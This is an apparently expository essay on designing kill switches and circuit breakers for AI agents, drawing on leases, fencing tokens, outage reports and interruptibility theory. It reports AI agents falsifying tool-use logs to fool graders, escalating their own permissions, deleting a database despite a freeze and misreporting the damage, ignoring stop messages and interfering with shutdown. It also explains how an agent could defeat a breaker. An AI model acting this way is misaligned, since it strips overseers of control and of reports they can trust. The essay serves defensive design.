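Here m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. If a 10-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and 0.005 seconds to process at each end, and the allowance is 0.5 seconds, the holder can rely on it for 9.39 seconds.

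Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not a lease holder that ignores the expiry time. A faulty agent might ignore it, so the gateway has to check the lease. They also explain that a server that has kept no detailed record of its leases should, when it restarts after a crash, wait for the longest term it might have granted. A restarted breaker should likewise assume that the agent can still write until that time has passed.

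### A write that arrives after the suspension

A lease cannot stop a refund that passes the gateway in time and then gets delayed on its way to the payments service. A fencing token, a number that rises with each grant of authority, lets the payments service recognise the refund as old:

1. At 14:00 the agent receives authority under number 33, and the gateway attaches that number to each of its writes.
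2. Just before 14:06 the gateway approves an $80 refund and forwards it, but a network fault holds up the message.
3. At 14:06 the breaker trips and instructs the payments service to refuse any number below 34.
4. At 15:30 the manager resets the breaker, and the agent receives new authority under number 34.
5. At 15:31 the delayed refund arrives with number 33, and the payments service refuses it.

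Without the number, the payments service could only check whether the agent had authority at 15:31. It did, so the service would pay the old refund. Comparing the numbers also doesn't require a clock, so it works even if the computers' clocks differ.

Fencing tokens more often settle a conflict between two programs that both act as holder of the same lease. The resource stores the highest token number it has received, so the newer holder's first write locks out the older one. A suspended agent has no successor to send a higher number, so the breaker in this example must raise the minimum itself.

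The payments service has to compare the numbers and make the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, the breaker could raise the minimum after the comparison but before the payment. If an outside payments company does not support fencing tokens, the shop can compare numbers only at its own gateway, and it cannot catch a refund that has already passed through.

### How an old check let an old plan overwrite a new one

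On 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, lost access to its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. The outage, the longest in this section, began with a check that was correct when the software made it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to automation that maintained the service's DNS records, which translate its name into its computers' network addresses.

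A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated a list of DNS names one by one.

That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays. While it was retrying its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The first Enactor then reached the main DynamoDB name and replaced the new plan with its own much older one, relying on a check that was correct when made but was now out of date. Meanwhile, the second Enactor had begun deleting very old plans, and it deleted the one the first Enactor had just applied. The main DynamoDB name now had no addresses, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

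The plans were ordered from oldest to newest, much like fencing tokens. Each update ran as a transaction, so two Enactors could not mix their plans under a single name. If each transaction had also checked that the incoming plan was newer than the one it was replacing, it would have rejected the old plan.

The shop could make the same mistake if it checks the ledger at 14:04 and pays 30 seconds later, after a clerk has refunded the same order by hand. To prevent this, it can check the remaining balance and subtract the refund in one database transaction before it pays.

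*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a software layer that controls what AI agents may do, repeats its checks immediately before an action leaves the system. To change a code repository, an agent must submit a token that summarises the repository's state when the agent last read it. The software locks the repository, compares the token with the current state, and refuses the change if they differ.

A breaker that suspended the Enactors when the address list became empty would have acted too late, because the automation could no longer repair the list. A guard that blocked any write leaving the name without addresses would have prevented the outage. AWS engineers finished restoring the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., but some customers could not connect until 2:40 because their computers had cached the bad records. A cached credential delays a revocation in the same way.

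AWS staff then suspended write authority manually by disabling the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. These had failed in only one region, but the same flaw could have caused an outage anywhere. AWS said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

The outage also exposed a drawback of leases. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired that night. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones. When DynamoDB recovered, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the backlog. Engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14, and every server had a lease again by 5:28, three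 hours after the original fault was repaired.

### Restoring an agent without its old permissions

Operators often save a checkpoint of a long-running agent, which is a copy of its memory and settings that they can use to restart it. Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint on Monday, when the agent is allowed to issue refunds, and the breaker revokes that permission on Tuesday. If someone restarts the agent from Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday and the software restores the permissions saved in it, the agent can issue refunds again.

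*Agent libOS* prevents this by giving a new agent started from a checkpoint only the permissions that appear in the checkpoint, still exist and fall within the limits set for its task. For example, the Monday copy might allow the agent to issue refunds, edit orders and send e-mail, while the current list contains only orders and e-mail, and the task allows only refunds and e-mail. The restored agent could then only send e-mail.

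The software also drops permissions that allow a limited number of uses, since a single-use permission could otherwise work once in every copy. It discards any actions the agent had chosen but not yet carried out when the operator saved the checkpoint, so a refund pending on Monday cannot go out on Wednesday. Similarly, an agent can give its subagents only its own permissions or narrower ones.

Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, and none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised. When the step that trims a restored agent's permissions was removed, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised. This confirms that the step has an effect, but the only evidence is a single action. Because scripts chose the actions, the test doesn't show what a language model would attempt if it were trying to get round the rules. Zhang also doesn't claim that the system fully isolates an agent. If an agent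 has separate permission to run ordinary programs, those programs have all the rights of the user account they run under.

### Reducing authority in steps

A breaker can also reduce an agent's authority instead of withdrawing it completely. The shop might first cap refunds at $20, then allow the agent only to draft refunds for staff to approve, and finally limit it to read-only access.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes restricting the system in stages. If a measurement crosses a hard threshold, the system permits fewer actions. If the measurement keeps crossing the threshold, the system switches to a more cautious policy. If the risk stays high, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses a continuous scale. It estimates an upper limit on unobserved risk and allows an action only if its capacity exceeds that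 estimate by a safety margin. This rule can respond to an agent whose behavior has drifted even though its permissions are unchanged, but the protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

Partial limits allow some of the harm to continue. In the Saturday example, a $20 limit would reduce the faulty agent's losses over 45 minutes from $3,600 to $900, while a full suspension would reduce them to zero. A size limit also doesn't stop an agent from refunding the wrong orders. Restricting authority in steps makes more sense when the fault is uncertain and customers depend on the agent's work.

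*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) divides authority more finely, for both software agents and robots. Five "gears", which include observing, suggesting, planning and executing, determine what an agent may do at a given moment. Above them, four governance states (Stable, Meta, Assisted and Regulated) determine how much autonomy the system has overall.

They report that their system detected 99.6% of anomalies in 10,000 simulated episodes with three robot arms in an assembly cell, against 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. If each episode contained one fault, random variation would change the 99.6% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But that precision applies only to the simulation, and faults in a factory may differ from the simulated ones.

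Ramaswamy and Wang based the size of their faults on *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, a dataset from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST programmed a UR5, a common industrial arm, to stop at random positions under different temperatures, loads and speeds, and measured how far off it was. These measurements give realistic sizes for position errors. They don't measure how often a working robot fails or cover other faults, such as a dropped part or a bad plan from a language model.

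The baseline is also too weak to make the comparison informative. A detector that raised an alarm in half the episodes at random would catch about half the faults, so one that catches 2.1% is barely responding to them. A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm in every episode would score 100%. The 99.6% also doesn't measure how much harm the gears prevented, which matters most for a breaker.

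Detection results are more modest in tests on physical robots. *RoboMonitor* (2026), a program that watches robots for failed tasks, detected 11 of 12 failures in a simulated sorting task and 15 of 18 when a real robot packed reels. Because the real task produced only 18 failures, the true detection rate for that task could plausibly be from about 59% to 96%. The real robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures, and the monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either test.

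### Safe states and half-finished work

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without doing much harm. In its safe state, the refund agent reads orders and drafts replies while all payments wait. But a system stopped in the middle of a task may be in a state its designers didn't consider.

Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, ended up in such a condition during the October outage. The credentials of some of its computers expired before the service could renew them. This was safe in itself, but Redshift's automation then began replacing those computers. It could not start new ones, and the half-finished replacement left the affected clusters in a "modifying" state in which customers could not run queries. AWS did not restore the last of them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

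Software can undo an unfinished transaction within a single database by restoring every record to its earlier value. But a refund involves both the shop's ledger and an outside payments service, and restoring the ledger does not cancel the payment. *Agent libOS* therefore records an intended action before sending it, and after a crash it works out how far the action got. The shop could do the same for a suspended refund.

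| State of the refund when the breaker trips | What the shop knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but certainly not sent | No money has moved | Cancel it and release the reserved amount |
| Sent, with no reply | The customer may have the money | Mark it "unknown" and ask the payments service, without sending it again |
| Sent and confirmed | The customer has the money | Finish the ledger entry |

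In the middle case, Zhang's software never resends the action automatically. If the outside service offers a way to look for a receipt, the software may do so. Otherwise, a person has to find out what happened.

In the last case, the shop still needs to record payments in its ledger after the agent has lost its authority to write. The gateway should make those entries under its own account, so that suspending the agent cannot leave a payment unrecorded.

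Another write, such as a cancellation, can reverse some completed actions, but the agent may not be able to make that write. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, discussed a news report in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal. Suspending it would have left the customer off the list until the gym's staff restored the place.

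### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Some systems are unsafe when they do nothing. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a chemical plant can overheat if its controller stops adjusting the valves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an unnecessary restriction on a robot may make it freeze in the middle of a task.

Too many stops can also endanger software. During the AWS outage, an automatic check kept marking healthy parts of the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, as faulty. The system then took capacity out of service, leaving some customers' applications with too little to handle their traffic. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which returned the healthy capacity to use. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

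The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture transfers control instead of ending it. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a simpler controller, which engineers can test much more thoroughly, is the backup. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the wider family of such designs as runtime assurance, in which a separate layer can restrict an advanced component's unsafe decisions.

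The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the invariant from failing, so the trip condition must be stricter than the invariant itself. Suppose a vehicle must never hit an obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. At 20 meters a second, with brakes that reduce its speed by 5 meters a second every second, it needs 40 meters to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the vehicle travels another 10 meters first, so the module must act at least 50 meters from the obstacle. At 30 meters a second, that distance is 105 meters.

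*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several moves ahead, to keep a fallback available. At each step, the method calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that can bring the system into a set of safe states within a fixed number of moves. It changes the normal plan only as much as needed to preserve the fallback. A drone using this method would not fly so far over water that it could no longer reach a landing place. The fallback relies on a separate measurement, so it still works when the main perception system becomes unreliable. The less perception error the designers choose to tolerate, the more readily the system switches to the fallback.

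The same approach can work for an agent that only changes records. If a hospital's breaker suspends the agent that orders urgent supplies, a simple program could order 100 units of a medicine whenever stock falls below 50. It would ignore discounts and expected demand, but it would keep the hospital stocked while staff investigated. The program also needs write authority, so the hospital must limit and test it as carefully as the agent.

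### When the power to pause expires

Leases make an agent's authority expire, but the power to suspend that authority can also expire. Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold customers' money in pools and carry out trades without an operator's approval. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw to drain money from some of the pools. Each pool could be paused only for a limited time after its creation, and that time had passed for some older pools, so nobody could pause them during the attack.

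It makes sense to limit how long anyone can pause a pool, because whoever holds that power can also freeze customers' money, and customers may not want to trust anyone with it forever. But a time limit relies on the code being safe by the time it expires, and the flaw in Balancer's contracts outlasted the limit. When the power to pause expires, a contract could stop accepting deposits but still allow withdrawals, so the amount of unprotected money would shrink as customers took theirs out.

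## How a kill switch can depend on the system it stops

Balancer's operators could have known in advance when their power to pause would run out. Other weaknesses in a kill switch are harder to notice, because the switch works in ordinary tests and fails only when the system it is meant to stop goes wrong. This can happen when the switch depends on that system, meaning that a fault in the system, or something the system does, can keep the switch from working.

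A breaker on write authority can depend on its target in five ways.

| Form of dependence | What the breaker needs | How the shop's breaker could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A true reading of the state | The agent fills in the ledger that the monitor reads |
| Execution | A program that keeps running | The monitor runs on the agent's server, which has frozen |
| Infrastructure | A path for the stop command | The agent's requests have overloaded the login service the manager needs |
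| Configuration | Rules that the agent cannot change | The agent can edit the file that holds the refund limit |
| Cooperation | An agent that obeys | The stop is only a message to the agent |

### Evidence that the agent supplies

The shop's monitor reads the ledger instead of the agent's summary of its own work, but the ledger is no more reliable than the summary if the agent fills it in. Suppose the agent sends a second $80 refund on order 1041 and crashes before recording it. The ledger still shows $80 paid and $80 refunded, so the breaker doesn't trip. If the agent records the refund under the wrong order number, the breaker may miss it too.

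Agents have also falsified records on purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found altered records of tool use in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

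Both statements can be true. They may describe different logs, and a log that nobody can edit may still contain entries that were false when written. Likewise, a hash chain like the one in Fatmi's gateway reveals later changes but not entries that were false when written. The inquiry's scope did not include checking OpenAI's report, so the statement about the monitors' logs rests on the company's own investigation.

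The models were trying to fool the programs that graded their tasks, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were also trying to mislead human reviewers. A circuit breaker is also a program, so a model could try to fool it too. The models described their attempts openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI's expanded monitoring now examines. This helps as long as models keep doing so, but a monitor that relies on their reasoning still depends on the system it monitors.

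A designer can test for this dependence by falsifying the agent's reports. In a copy of the shop's system, a script can send an excessive refund to a dummy customer and report that it sent nothing. If the breaker doesn't trip, it is relying on the report.

The shop can avoid the problem by reading payments from the payments service, but an independent source is sometimes slower. If the service supplies its list once an hour, an agent that wrongly refunds $80 every minute can pay out $4,800 before the breaker can detect it. The shop could test the ledger immediately and also compare it with the service's list every hour, tripping the breaker if they differ.

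### A watchdog on the processor it guarded

A breaker that runs on the same computer as its target stops when that computer stops. A partial failure is more misleading, because the target's health check can keep reporting that the target is healthy after its important parts have failed.

A watchdog of this kind featured in the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. Software in the car's engine computer controlled the throttle, which regulates engine power. The main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, and a hardware watchdog was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped checking in.

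*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr presented as an expert witness for the plaintiffs, argues that this watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. The processor's clock regularly triggered the routine that sent the check-in signal, so the watchdog could keep receiving the signal after a task died. By Barr's count, the watchdog responded to the death of one of the 24 tasks, and other safeguards responded to the deaths of eight. The other 15 deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

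Barr also found that the software's five fail-safe modes, which could limit or shut off the engine, all ran inside a single task, known at the trial as Task X. Task X also calculated how far to open the throttle. If the task stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the fail-safes meant to close it would stop too.

Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs against Toyota, describes the general problem in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* in terms of fault containment regions. A fault containment region is a part of a system that keeps its faults from spreading outside it. Within the region, a fault can do any amount of damage, including to a fail-safe designed to detect it.

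Toyota's design had a separate monitoring chip, but the two accelerator pedal signals that were supposed to check each other entered through the same component on that chip. A fault there could have corrupted both signals without creating a mismatch, so the chip did not provide fully independent evidence.

Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. Its lawyer suggested that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. Its software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The U.S. Department of Transportation had also investigated the cars, with help from NASA engineers who analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, and announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Koopman objects that NASA had limited time and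 information, did not analyse the monitoring chip's software and did not exonerate the system.

Barr's explanation of the crash has a weakness too. If Task X died and the driver then pressed the brake, a check running on the monitoring chip would close the throttle after about a fifth of a second. Barr replied that if the driver is already braking when the task dies, even lightly, the check does not act until the driver's foot is completely off the brake. In the test he used to show this, the driver was pressing both pedals when the task died, but Barr did not believe that the driver in the crash had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

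The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The cause of the crash is still open to dispute, because the verdict required only that the plaintiffs' explanation be more likely than not, and Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. The criticism of the watchdog doesn't depend on that cause, because a watchdog that keeps receiving its signal after most tasks have stopped is a poor safeguard. According to Barr, Toyota's expert had not rebutted this part of his analysis.

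Even rare faults matter in a large fleet. Koopman assumes 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and if each is driven for an hour a day, that adds up to 157 million hours a year. At Koopman's rate, one model year of cars would have about 31 dangerous faults a year, and the fail-safes catch only some of them.

The plaintiffs' engineers tested for this dependence by killing individual tasks and seeing which safeguards responded. The shop can test its monitor the same way, for example by freezing the part that reads the ledger while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running. If the agent keeps its write authority, the heartbeat isn't enough to show that the monitor is working.

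A heartbeat is better if the monitor can produce it only by completing a check. Once a minute, a separate program could add an order with an excessive refund to a test ledger, and the gateway could suspend the agent unless the monitor reported that order. To report it, the monitor would have to read the ledger, apply the trip condition and send the correct result. This works only if the monitor checks the test ledger with the same code it uses for the real one.

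### How Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage

A kill switch can run on healthy hardware and still fail because it shares code with its target. Cloudflare operates a network that delivers websites and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December 2025 its staff were enlarging the memory that holds incoming requests for inspection, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in popular web software. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size and was not needed at the time, so staff turned it off with a kill switch designed for malfunctioning rules.

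Most rules in Cloudflare's software block a request, log it or skip further checks. The testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules and stores their results. The failure took three steps:

1. The kill switch told the software to skip the "execute" rule, and the software did so correctly.
2. Because the rule had not run, it left no results.
3. A later part of the same program tried to read those results, found nothing and failed, so visitors received an error message.

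The mistake had been in the code for years. Cloudflare's staff followed the standard procedure. They had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. A newer version of the program, written in a language that prevents this type of mistake, did not fail.

The change took effect at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

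The kill switch spread quickly because it used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. An emergency stop needs that speed, but turning off an unused testing tool was not an emergency. A gradual rollout would have revealed the fault while it affected only a few servers. Operators can keep a fast route for emergencies and use a slower one for routine changes.

The corresponding test is to apply the switch to each type of component it can disable and check that everything else still works. For instance, if the shop's software expects a receipt number after each refund, a refusal from the gateway might crash it and take down order lookups too, in which case the shop's intended breaker would act as a kill switch.

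After the outage, Cloudflare planned to make its software keep running when a configuration file is corrupt, either by returning to a known good state or by letting traffic through unchecked. This "fail-open" approach, part of a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025), suits a service whose customers lose their websites when requests fail. But the shop's breaker should still refuse writes when its rules are corrupt.

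### When the stop command cannot get through

A stop command has to reach its target, and the person who sends it usually has to log in first. If the target has brought down the network or the login service, the command may never arrive. OpenAI's agents caused this kind of failure when their traffic overwhelmed the package store.

Facebook's engineers lost access to their own systems on 4 October 2021, when the company's services went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centers. A command meant to check the backbone's available capacity disconnected the whole network.

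Facebook had an audit tool that checks commands to prevent such mistakes, but a bug kept it from blocking this one. The company declined to add to its published account when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool depended on the network it was protecting or contained an unrelated mistake.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. If one of Facebook's smaller sites loses contact with the data centers, its DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the rest of the internet, because the lost contact suggests a bad connection. This makes sense when one site has a problem, but with the backbone down, the DNS servers at every site stopped announcing themselves at once. Nobody outside could find Facebook's servers, although the DNS servers were still working.

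The engineers could not reach the data centers through the normal network, and the separate network for emergency access was down as well. Many of their internal tools also needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where its protections against intruders made the buildings slow to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it.

Facebook accepts slower recovery from a rare failure in exchange for better everyday security. A breaker's operator faces a similar choice, because an attacker can also use an emergency entrance. But stopping a system requires less authority than repairing it. Someone who stole the password for tripping the shop's breaker could interrupt refunds but not issue any, whereas someone who stole the reset password could put a faulty agent back to work. The shop can therefore make the trip control easy to reach and protect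 the reset more strictly.

A designer can test for this dependence by disconnecting the main network and the login service, trying to stop the agent, and measuring how long it takes. The drill should remove everything the agent could plausibly bring down. Facebook had long practised losing a data center or an entire region, but never its whole backbone.

If the command fails to arrive in the drill, a lease can suspend write authority instead, but only if the gateway can tell, without contacting the failed service, that the lease has expired. Otherwise the lease depends on that service just as the command does.

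### When the agent can change the breaker's rules

An agent that can change a breaker's settings can control the breaker. Suppose the refund agent also helps the shop's programmers and can edit the file that limits refunds to ten an hour. When a product recall brings in 200 requests, the gateway refuses most of them. The agent treats the refusals as a fault and raises the limit to 1,000. The breaker still works as designed, but the new limit is too high to protect the shop.

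OpenAI describes an agent in training that changed its own permissions to finish an ordinary task. The agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, changed a system file to give itself the same rights, and used them to alter the post. The training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

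The agent changed permissions rather than a breaker's rules, but with administrator rights it could have changed any rules stored on the same machine. Needing to set the time on a post was enough reason for it to change the permissions, without any desire to gain power or evade supervision being necessary.

An agent can move a breaker's threshold without editing anything if the breaker calculates that threshold from the agent's own recent behavior, as AgentCity's freeze does.

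Indirect control over the rules is harder to find than direct control. A designer can look for it in three steps:

1. List every account and program that can change the breaker's rules.
2. Add every account and program that can control something already on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing, and check that the agent is not on it.

At the shop, perhaps only an installation program can write to the rules file, so the agent is not on the first list. But the program copies whatever is in the shop's code repository, and the agent can approve changes there, so the agent joins the list in the next round.

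The list can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a security gap. It recommends having AI agents continually attack the most important conditions to test whether they still hold. The shop could start with a simpler check. For example, a nightly script could use a copy of the agent's permissions to try to change the refund limit on a test system, and the attempt should always fail.

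OpenAI is also adding technical controls to prevent its research workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The equivalent for a breaker is to keep its rules under an account that no agent can use and to require a person to approve each change.

### When the stop is only an instruction

Some apparent controls are just instructions, and work only if the agent follows them. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He declared a code freeze, which normally means nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction in capital letters. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives.

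The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Lemkin reported that the agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he later restored it. He therefore could not rely on the agent to obey the freeze or to describe the damage accurately.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. Separating the databases protects live data better, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

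An instruction can also disappear from an agent's working text. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose inbox an OpenClaw agent deleted in February 2026, had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. She later explained that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation, and her instruction was lost. She messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer it was using and stopped it there.

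The agent had worked well on a smaller test inbox, but the problem could not have appeared there because the conversation never became long enough for the software to condense it. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account would have been a better way to stop it remotely, since the mail service would have rejected the next deletion without relying on the agent to stop itself.

To test whether a kill switch depends on the agent's cooperation, a designer can replace the agent with a short script that has the same permissions, ignores every message and tries to change a dummy record once a second. The designer then activates the kill switch. If the changes continue, the switch works only on an agent that cooperates. An experiment with a well-behaved model can't replace this test, because the model might stop when told to during the experiment but not later.

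In experiments, some language models have interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

### What the off-switch game proves

Some researchers have asked whether designers could give a system a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that is considering an action but unsure how much a person would value it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

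Let U be the action's value to the person, with zero as the value of switching off. If the robot acts immediately, it expects a value of E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot can therefore expect E[max(U, 0)], and its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

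The incentive Δ is never negative. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero.

Suppose the refund agent considers an unusual refund equally likely to gain the shop $60 in future business or to lose it $40. Paying immediately has an expected value of $10. If the agent waits for a manager who always decides correctly, the shop gains $60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of $30, which is $20 more than paying immediately.

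This result depends on the manager's judgment and the agent's uncertainty. If the manager decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 30 − 50e dollars, which is better than paying immediately only if e is below 40%. If the agent is instead 95% confident that the refund will gain $60, paying immediately is worth $55 and waiting is worth 57 − 59e dollars, so waiting is better only if e is below about 3.4%. An agent that is certain the refund is good gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose money if the manager might make a mistake.

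The proof also assumes that the robot's only aim is to serve the person's interests, and that it treats the person's decision as evidence about those interests. The refund agent built to collect good reviews doesn't meet these conditions, because its goal is fixed and a manager who stops its refunds only reduces the number of good reviews. The model also leaves out software faults, which could prevent a robot from processing a stop command even when it has every reason to accept it.

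The model also leaves out any loss from waiting. If the customer would leave after a minute without a reply, the agent would have to subtract the resulting loss from the value of waiting. In the example with an infallible manager, paying immediately would be better if the delay cost more than $20.

### What safe interruptibility proves

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong consider a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A system that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its rewards. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot outside and carry it back in, so it may learn to stay indoors.

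Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting indoors, but people interrupt half its trips outside, and it earns nothing for those. If it learns from these results, it values a trip at an average of 5 points and stays indoors. The interruptions have changed which task it prefers, although people only wanted to protect it from the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not affect what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of a step from the best action available afterwards, whether or not the robot takes it. The best action after going outside is to fetch a box, which is worth 10 points. Interrupting the robot doesn't change that estimate, so it still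 learns that going outside is better than staying in.

Another method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes, so its estimate includes the interruptions and comes to 5 points. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if it is changed slightly to use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. They also construct an idealised, uncomputable learner with a similar property for a broad class of predictable environments.

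Safe interruptibility removes one incentive to resist interruption, but it doesn't ensure that the interruption works. The theory assumes that an outside mechanism can override the robot's actions during an interruption. If the robot could lock the door to keep people from reaching it, the theory would not give them another way to interrupt it. The proofs also don't cover the methods that companies commonly use to train language models.

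The result for Q-learning requires an environment with a finite number of states, and the robot must keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, because the robot would never learn what happens when it finishes the actions they prevent. Their probability can rise towards one during training if it rises slowly enough. Missing some interruptions early in training is acceptable for a robot that might get wet, but a breaker on real refunds must not miss violations while the agent learns. The shop would have to train such an agent in a simulation and use a separate breaker whenever the agent handled real money.

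## How much protection a second, independent safeguard adds

A breaker may depend on the system it is meant to suspend in a way nobody has noticed, so an organization might add a second breaker as a backup. The backup helps less the more often both breakers miss the same violation.

### What independence means

Two events A and B are independent if the probability of A is the same whether or not B has happened, that is, P(A | B) = P(A). Suppose the shop has one monitor that reads the ledger and a second that reads the payments service's own list, and each misses 1 violation in 100. If their misses are independent, the second monitor catches 99% of the violations that the first misses, so both miss only 1 in 10,000.

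Safeguards in separate places are not necessarily independent. If the shop runs two copies of the ledger monitor in different cities, a fire in one building leaves the other copy running. But if the agent issues a refund without recording it in the ledger, both copies miss it.

Safeguards written by different people can still fail together. Two programmers who have never met may both forget to count store credit because the shop's written rules mention only refunds. Separating the machines or the programmers removes some causes of shared failure, but only evidence about actual failures can show how many remain.

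### The beta factor

The beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen cover in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures has a common cause that disables both safeguards. The remaining failures are independent. If each safeguard misses a violation with probability p, both miss it with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each safeguard misses 1% of violations (p = 0.01) and a tenth of those misses have a cause that defeats both safeguards (β = 0.1), the pair misses a fraction 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081 of violations, or about 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times as many as it would miss if the misses were independent.

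More than 90% of these joint misses come from the common cause, so a third safeguard with the same weakness improves the miss rate only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Halving β to 0.05 improves it to 1 in 1,694 with just two safeguards. The shop should therefore look for shared causes before it buys more monitors.

The shop can estimate the overlap by collecting 100 test violations that the ledger monitor misses and testing the list monitor on them. The list monitor should miss about one of them if the two monitors' misses are independent, and about eleven if β is 0.1.

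Similarly, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses a deficiency in one component of a reactor, it also adjusts the probability that its redundant counterparts will fail from the same cause. In the NRC's experience, such shared failures often contribute substantially to the risk.

### Voting among channels

If a breaker has several monitors, its designer must decide how many have to detect a violation before it trips. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless writes.

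| What trips the breaker | Misses per 10,000 violations if independent | Misses per 10,000 violations with β = 0.1 | False trips per 10,000 harmless writes if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 11 | 199 |
| Both of two channels | 199 | 189 | 1 |
| Any two of three channels | 3 | 12 | 3 |

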